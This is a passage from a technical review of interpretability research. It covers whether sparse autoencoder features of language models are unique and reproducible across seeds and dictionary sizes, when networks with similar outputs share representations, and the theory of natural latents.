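$$W_1^\top W_1 = (W^\top W)^{1/2}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the function the network computes, so the dot products between hidden activations do too. The axes are still undetermined, because rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the size of the weights. This matches Braun and colleagues' finding that, in the solutions with the smallest weights, the hidden activations look arbitrary but the table of similarities between them is fixed.

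Braun and colleagues suggest that both artificial networks and brains favour such solutions because they are robust, which would explain why researchers often find similar representations in the two. Trained models provide some support for this. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks towards such solutions, and Kim found that paired matrices in eight public models were already close to equal in size. However, the exact results cover only linear networks, and Braun and colleagues rely on simulations for nonlinear ones.

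The most robust solution can also be harder to interpret. In the example with the tree of items, the solution with the smallest weights was the most robust to noise in the weights, but the similarities between its hidden activations showed the tree only weakly because they also reflected the random input lists. The solution with the smallest hidden activations showed the tree clearly but was less robust to that noise.

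## Choosing features by sparsity and checking that repeated fits agree

Whitening leaves the axes free to rotate, but a sparse autoencoder usually picks out particular directions because it is trained to combine only a few at a time. However, a second run on the same network often picks out different ones.

### How the penalty picks directions

A sparse autoencoder has two parts, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write essentially as

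$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a longer list $z$, called the code. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder then approximately reconstructs $h$ from $z$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of that direction in the activation. If one column is a fur direction and another is a whiskers direction, the code for a photograph of a cat should have positive numbers in the two matching entries and zeros nearly everywhere else.

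Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the absolute sum of the code. Training could evade the penalty by halving the code and doubling the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1. TopK autoencoders, a more recent design, have no penalty. They keep the $k$ largest entries of each code and set the rest to zero.

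Reconstruction error alone can't determine the directions. Suppose there are as many directions as dimensions, all at right angles. For any rotation $R$ of the code, $W_{\text{dec}}z = (W_{\text{dec}}R^\top)(Rz)$, so a rotated set of directions rebuilds the same activations from rotated codes. The penalty on the code's absolute sum rules out most of these rotations. A code with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has an absolute sum of 1. Rotation keeps its Euclidean length at 1, but a code of that length has an absolute sum above 1 unless all but one of its entries are zero. A rotation that leaves the penalty unchanged for every code can therefore only reorder the axes and flip their signs, and requiring nonnegative entries rules out the sign flips.

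### Fur and whiskers, apart and together

The penalty favours the right directions only if the features occur separately often enough. Suppose fur is the first axis and whiskers the second, each with strength 1, and we compare these axes with axes rotated by 45 degrees, allowing negative entries for simplicity.

| Photograph shows | Code on original axes | Absolute sum | Absolute sum on rotated axes |
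|---|---|---|---|
| fur only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 |
| whiskers only | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| both | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

If the features never occur together, the original axes give a lower sparsity penalty. If they always occur together, the rotated axes give a lower penalty, because one of them points along "fur and whiskers" and the other is never needed. Minimizing the penalty then merges the two features into one. Among photographs that show at least one of the features, let $p$ be the fraction that show both. The average penalty is $1 + p$ on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones, so the rotated axes give the lower average once $p$ exceeds about 0.41.

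An autoencoder with room for a third direction can keep the separate directions for fur and whiskers and add one for the two together. The average sparsity penalty is then $1 + 0.41p$, which is never higher than for either alternative. Leask and colleagues describe the same effect with three colours and three shapes. Six directions, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine directions, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do so with only one active at a time. The nine directions therefore give a sparser description, although colour and shape are the simpler properties.

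Sparsity also depends partly on the encoding. If $h = Dz$ exactly, then $Ah = (AD)z$, so the same code works after any invertible change of coordinates, and the number of nonzero entries stays the same. The sum of their absolute values can change, however, because directions must have length 1. If a re-encoding triples the first coordinate, the code for fur becomes 3 instead of 1, and fur contributes three times as much to the sum. Stretching also changes the reconstruction error. Fits should therefore agree between rotated encodings, but not between all equivalent ones.

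### When the sparse description is unique

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding that gives conditions under which sparsity determines the list of feature directions. The list must meet the spark condition, which requires that no activation can be written in two different ways with at most $k$ directions. If two lists meet this condition and both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, using at most $k$ directions for each activation, then the lists are the same up to order and scale.

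The list with fur, whiskers and "fur and whiskers" fails the spark condition for $k = 2$. The activation $(2, 1)$ can be written as two parts fur and one part whiskers, or as one part fur and 1.41 parts "fur and whiskers". Any three directions in the same plane cause this problem.

The theorem guarantees uniqueness for a suitable set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ activations, where $d$ is the number of directions. With 16,384 directions and $k = 64$, that is about $10^{363}$ activations. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover any real training run on a language model.

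*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines sparse coding with linear identifiability, the result that a network's outputs can determine a layer up to an invertible linear map. Sparse coding could then remove most of the remaining ambiguity and recover the properties behind the data, though not their order. This requires that the network reach the best possible solution, that every property matter for its task, and that each input have only a few of the properties.

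### Training the same autoencoder again

Researchers test uniqueness by training several autoencoders on the same activations and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The order of the directions is arbitrary, so researchers match each direction in one run with the most similar one in another.

In the newest of these studies, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained nine TopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Pythia-70M, the smallest model they used, with three seeds for each of three values of $k$. Each autoencoder learned 8,192 directions in a 512-dimensional activation space from a billion tokens. They called a direction stable if both of the other runs with the same $k$ contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. This threshold is high for 512 dimensions, and no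 pair reached it when they randomly rotated one run's directions. The stable share was 64% for $k = 64$, 56% for $k = 128$ and 3.4% for $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, 69% of directions never became active, but even among those in use, only about 16% were stable.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each direction reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, the share of stable directions fell sharply. Automatically generated descriptions of the directions could still score well on the random network, so comparing runs revealed a failure that the description scores did not.

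*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) had earlier found less agreement with a stricter criterion. It matched directions once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder weights, and counted a direction as shared only if both matches gave the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their directions, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the directions in one run had no partner in any of the other eight.

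Many of these unmatched directions had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in another run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. One run can therefore miss properties that another finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the directions are a useful way to divide activation space, not a universal list of what the model uses.

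Song and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. They paired the directions from two runs one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. After they searched for the settings that gave the most agreement, the average was 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. It was 0.96 for the most frequently active directions and 0.51 for the rarest.

| Study | Model | Directions | Measure of agreement | Result |
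|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, $k = 64$ | 8,192 | similarity of 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, $k = 64$ | 16,384 | similarity of 0.7 in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average similarity of pairs | 0.80 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | same partner twice, both similarities at least 0.7 | 42% |
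| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | same | 30% |

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of directions recur. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by reporting an average, a share above 0.7 and Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion together.

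The studies conflict over which design is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with the absolute-sum penalty than with TopK. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, who measured stable shares of 81% with the penalty and 52% with TopK at similar sparsity. However, the penalty left 17% of the variation in activations unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement with TopK designs. Their average includes directions that are rarely active, and the autoencoder with the penalty had many of these, which may explain the difference.

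Agreement might also be lower in ordinary use. Lim, Gerasimov, Paulo and their colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the runs easier to match.

### Poor training or real ambiguity

Two runs can disagree because one of them got stuck or because several answers are equally good. In the fur and whiskers example, suppose 20% of the photographs show both features. The original axes cost 1.2 on average and the axes at 45 degrees cost 1.41, but every small rotation away from 45 degrees raises the cost. A run that can only make small rotations that lower the cost will get stuck at 45 degrees if it starts within about 11 degrees of there. This happens for a quarter of random starting angles, and we can detect it from the run's higher cost.

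Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle, as they might for a property such as the time of day. If an autoencoder spaces its directions evenly around the circle, rotating them all by the same angle doesn't change the average loss. Two runs can then both reach the lowest possible loss without sharing any directions, so more training wouldn't make them agree.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to the many places where training can get stuck. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the possible causes in a theorem. They prove that two runs on different amounts of data converge on the same directions, up to order, if four conditions hold:

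- both runs have the same objective;
- the average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations as the samples grow;
- training approaches the lowest loss available on its sample;
- every solution with the lowest loss overall has the same directions.

Only a failure of the last condition is real ambiguity. A shortage of data also contributed to the disagreement in their experiments. They compared autoencoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a reference run on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched directions rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction error was already close to the reference run's at these smaller budgets, so a low error is not evidence that an autoencoder has found the reference's directions.

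Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, and the share of directions that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining 8%, but the plateau could come from permanently stuck runs as well as from ambiguity. Their geometric evidence is more specific, because the unstable directions from one run lay in roughly the same subspace as those from another, even though the individual directions differed.

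They then built artificial data in which ambiguity was likely. Of 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 80 were in general position and 20 lay in a single plane, which violates the spark condition. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs recovered much of their shared plane. This shows that ambiguity can produce the pattern found in GPT-2, but it may not explain all of it. When a subspace recurs across runs but the directions within it don't, an investigator should report the subspace.

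Directions with close neighbours in their own autoencoder were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas a crowded region would leave room for rotation. Matched directions were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest candidates had correlations near zero. This is good evidence that the matches are real, but weaker evidence against ambiguity among unstable directions, which have no match to examine. Close neighbours also don't have to share a plane, since ten directions can all be 60 degrees apart and still span ten dimensions.

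The unstable directions seem to affect the model less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable directions did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower frequency. Descriptions of the unstable directions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The researchers also collected directions from several runs, built a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, so an investigator can choose a more reproducible list with little loss in reconstruction quality.

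Repeated fits can disagree even when each finds directions close to the true ones. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 directions for data built from 80, the learned directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With the extra directions, each run could represent the same true direction in several acceptable ways. Fits can also agree on directions that the network doesn't use. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same axes every time unless two variances are equal, whether or not the network uses those axes.

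### Longer lists contain different features

Even perfect agreement between seeds would apply only to autoencoders of one size. Leask and colleagues asked whether the directions are canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 directions.

To test completeness, they inserted directions from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. A direction that reduced the reconstruction error added information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that increased the error duplicated information already represented there. Directions with a similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce the error. In the autoencoder with 1,536 directions, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 directions of the smallest autoencoder, including one that responded to the phrase "make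 sure".

To find out whether directions can be broken down, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It had to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions from a set of 2,304 simpler ones, using four on average. The parts of the direction for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation among the original directions, so the Einstein direction may contain information that its parts leave out.

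This is the "blue square" effect in a real model. A longer list can use fewer active entries by giving common combinations their own directions. Neither list is wrong, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the model has an Einstein feature. An investigator therefore has to report the autoencoder's size and sparsity along with the feature, and ideally check that the claim holds at other sizes.

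### Nearly equal outputs and different activations

All these runs examined the same network. Comparing features across separately trained networks is harder, because their activations may differ before anyone chooses directions. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues implies that if two networks give exactly the same output probabilities, their last layers are related by a linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee even an approximately linear relation.

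They measure the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages $\sum_y p(y)\log\big(p(y)/p'(y)\big)$ over the inputs and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that, for one photograph, one network gives cat, dog and ship the probabilities 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another network swaps the last two. The divergence for this photograph is only 0.0018. But the proof for exactly equal outputs depends on ratios of probabilities, and the ratio of dog to ship changes from 9 to 1/9. The divergence gives little weight to unlikely answers, although they contain much of the information about how the activations are arranged.

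Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction. In the first network, the activations for each answer form a cluster near that answer's final weights. The second network has the same clusters and weights, rearranged so that no linear map relates the two arrangements. The researchers then lengthen all the final weights, which makes both networks almost certain of the same answers. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the activations, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match, never exceeded 0.001.

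Something similar happened when they trained two classifiers of small photographs, each with only two numbers in its last hidden layer. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, and between cars and horses in the other. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that equally good networks can have different internal representations. It doesn't show that networks with nearly equal outputs can, because the divergence between these two networks' outputs was about 1.1.

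A different measure of closeness compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely answers count fully. If two networks are within $\varepsilon$ by this measure and some further conditions hold, the dissimilarity of their representations is guaranteed to be at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of activations in the layer. Since dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the bound is informative for a layer of 768 activations only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/1,536. The trained photograph classifiers weren't close enough for the bound to apply. In small artificial tasks, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. This is consistent with Roeder and colleagues, who found better linear matches between larger networks.

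### Variables that another model must also contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from the world that two models describe instead of from their activations. They consider two probabilistic models of the same pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains the observations with its own latent variable, a quantity that it doesn't observe directly. They ask when the first model's latent variable, $\Lambda$, must be a function of the second model's, $\Lambda'$, whatever $\Lambda'$ is. Three conditions are enough:

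- Agreement: both models give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Mediation: in each model, the latent variable accounts for everything that links the observations, so for someone who knows its value, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda$, and so does $X_2$ alone.

A latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is called natural. Temperature is approximately natural for two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. It can be measured from either region (redundancy), and given the temperature, the movements of molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other (mediation).

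The proof uses redundancy to write $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Once the value of $\Lambda'$ is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of $\Lambda'$ therefore allows just one value of $\Lambda$.

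Given agreement and mediation, redundancy is also necessary. The second model could use $X_1$ as its latent variable, since someone who knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more from it. For $\Lambda$ to be a function of every possible $\Lambda'$, it must be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$. If both models use natural latent variables, each variable determines the other, so the two differ only by relabelling.

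The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always reveals which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

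Many pairs of observations fail these conditions and so have no natural latent variable. The heights of two siblings are correlated, but no variable, unless it is constant, can be determined exactly from each height alone, so redundancy fails for any variable that could explain the correlation. Different ways of dividing the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$ can also give different natural variables, and the two models must use the same division.

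Fur might also fail the conditions. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the left and right halves of a photograph. Both halves may show fur, but they also share the lighting and the background colour, so fur alone doesn't satisfy mediation. A larger variable that includes all of these would have to be readable from each half, and the whiskers may be visible in only one. The second network may break the conditions too. A classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs can do this without representing everything that links the two halves, so it may contain nothing that satisfies mediation.

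Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function from $\Lambda'$ to $\Lambda$ can be. If the second network stores its variable as a scrambled serial number, that number still determines $\Lambda$, but the network's activation space may have no direction corresponding to $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which of their terms refer to the same natural variable. Finding the variable as a direction also requires assuming that the function is linear or at least simple.
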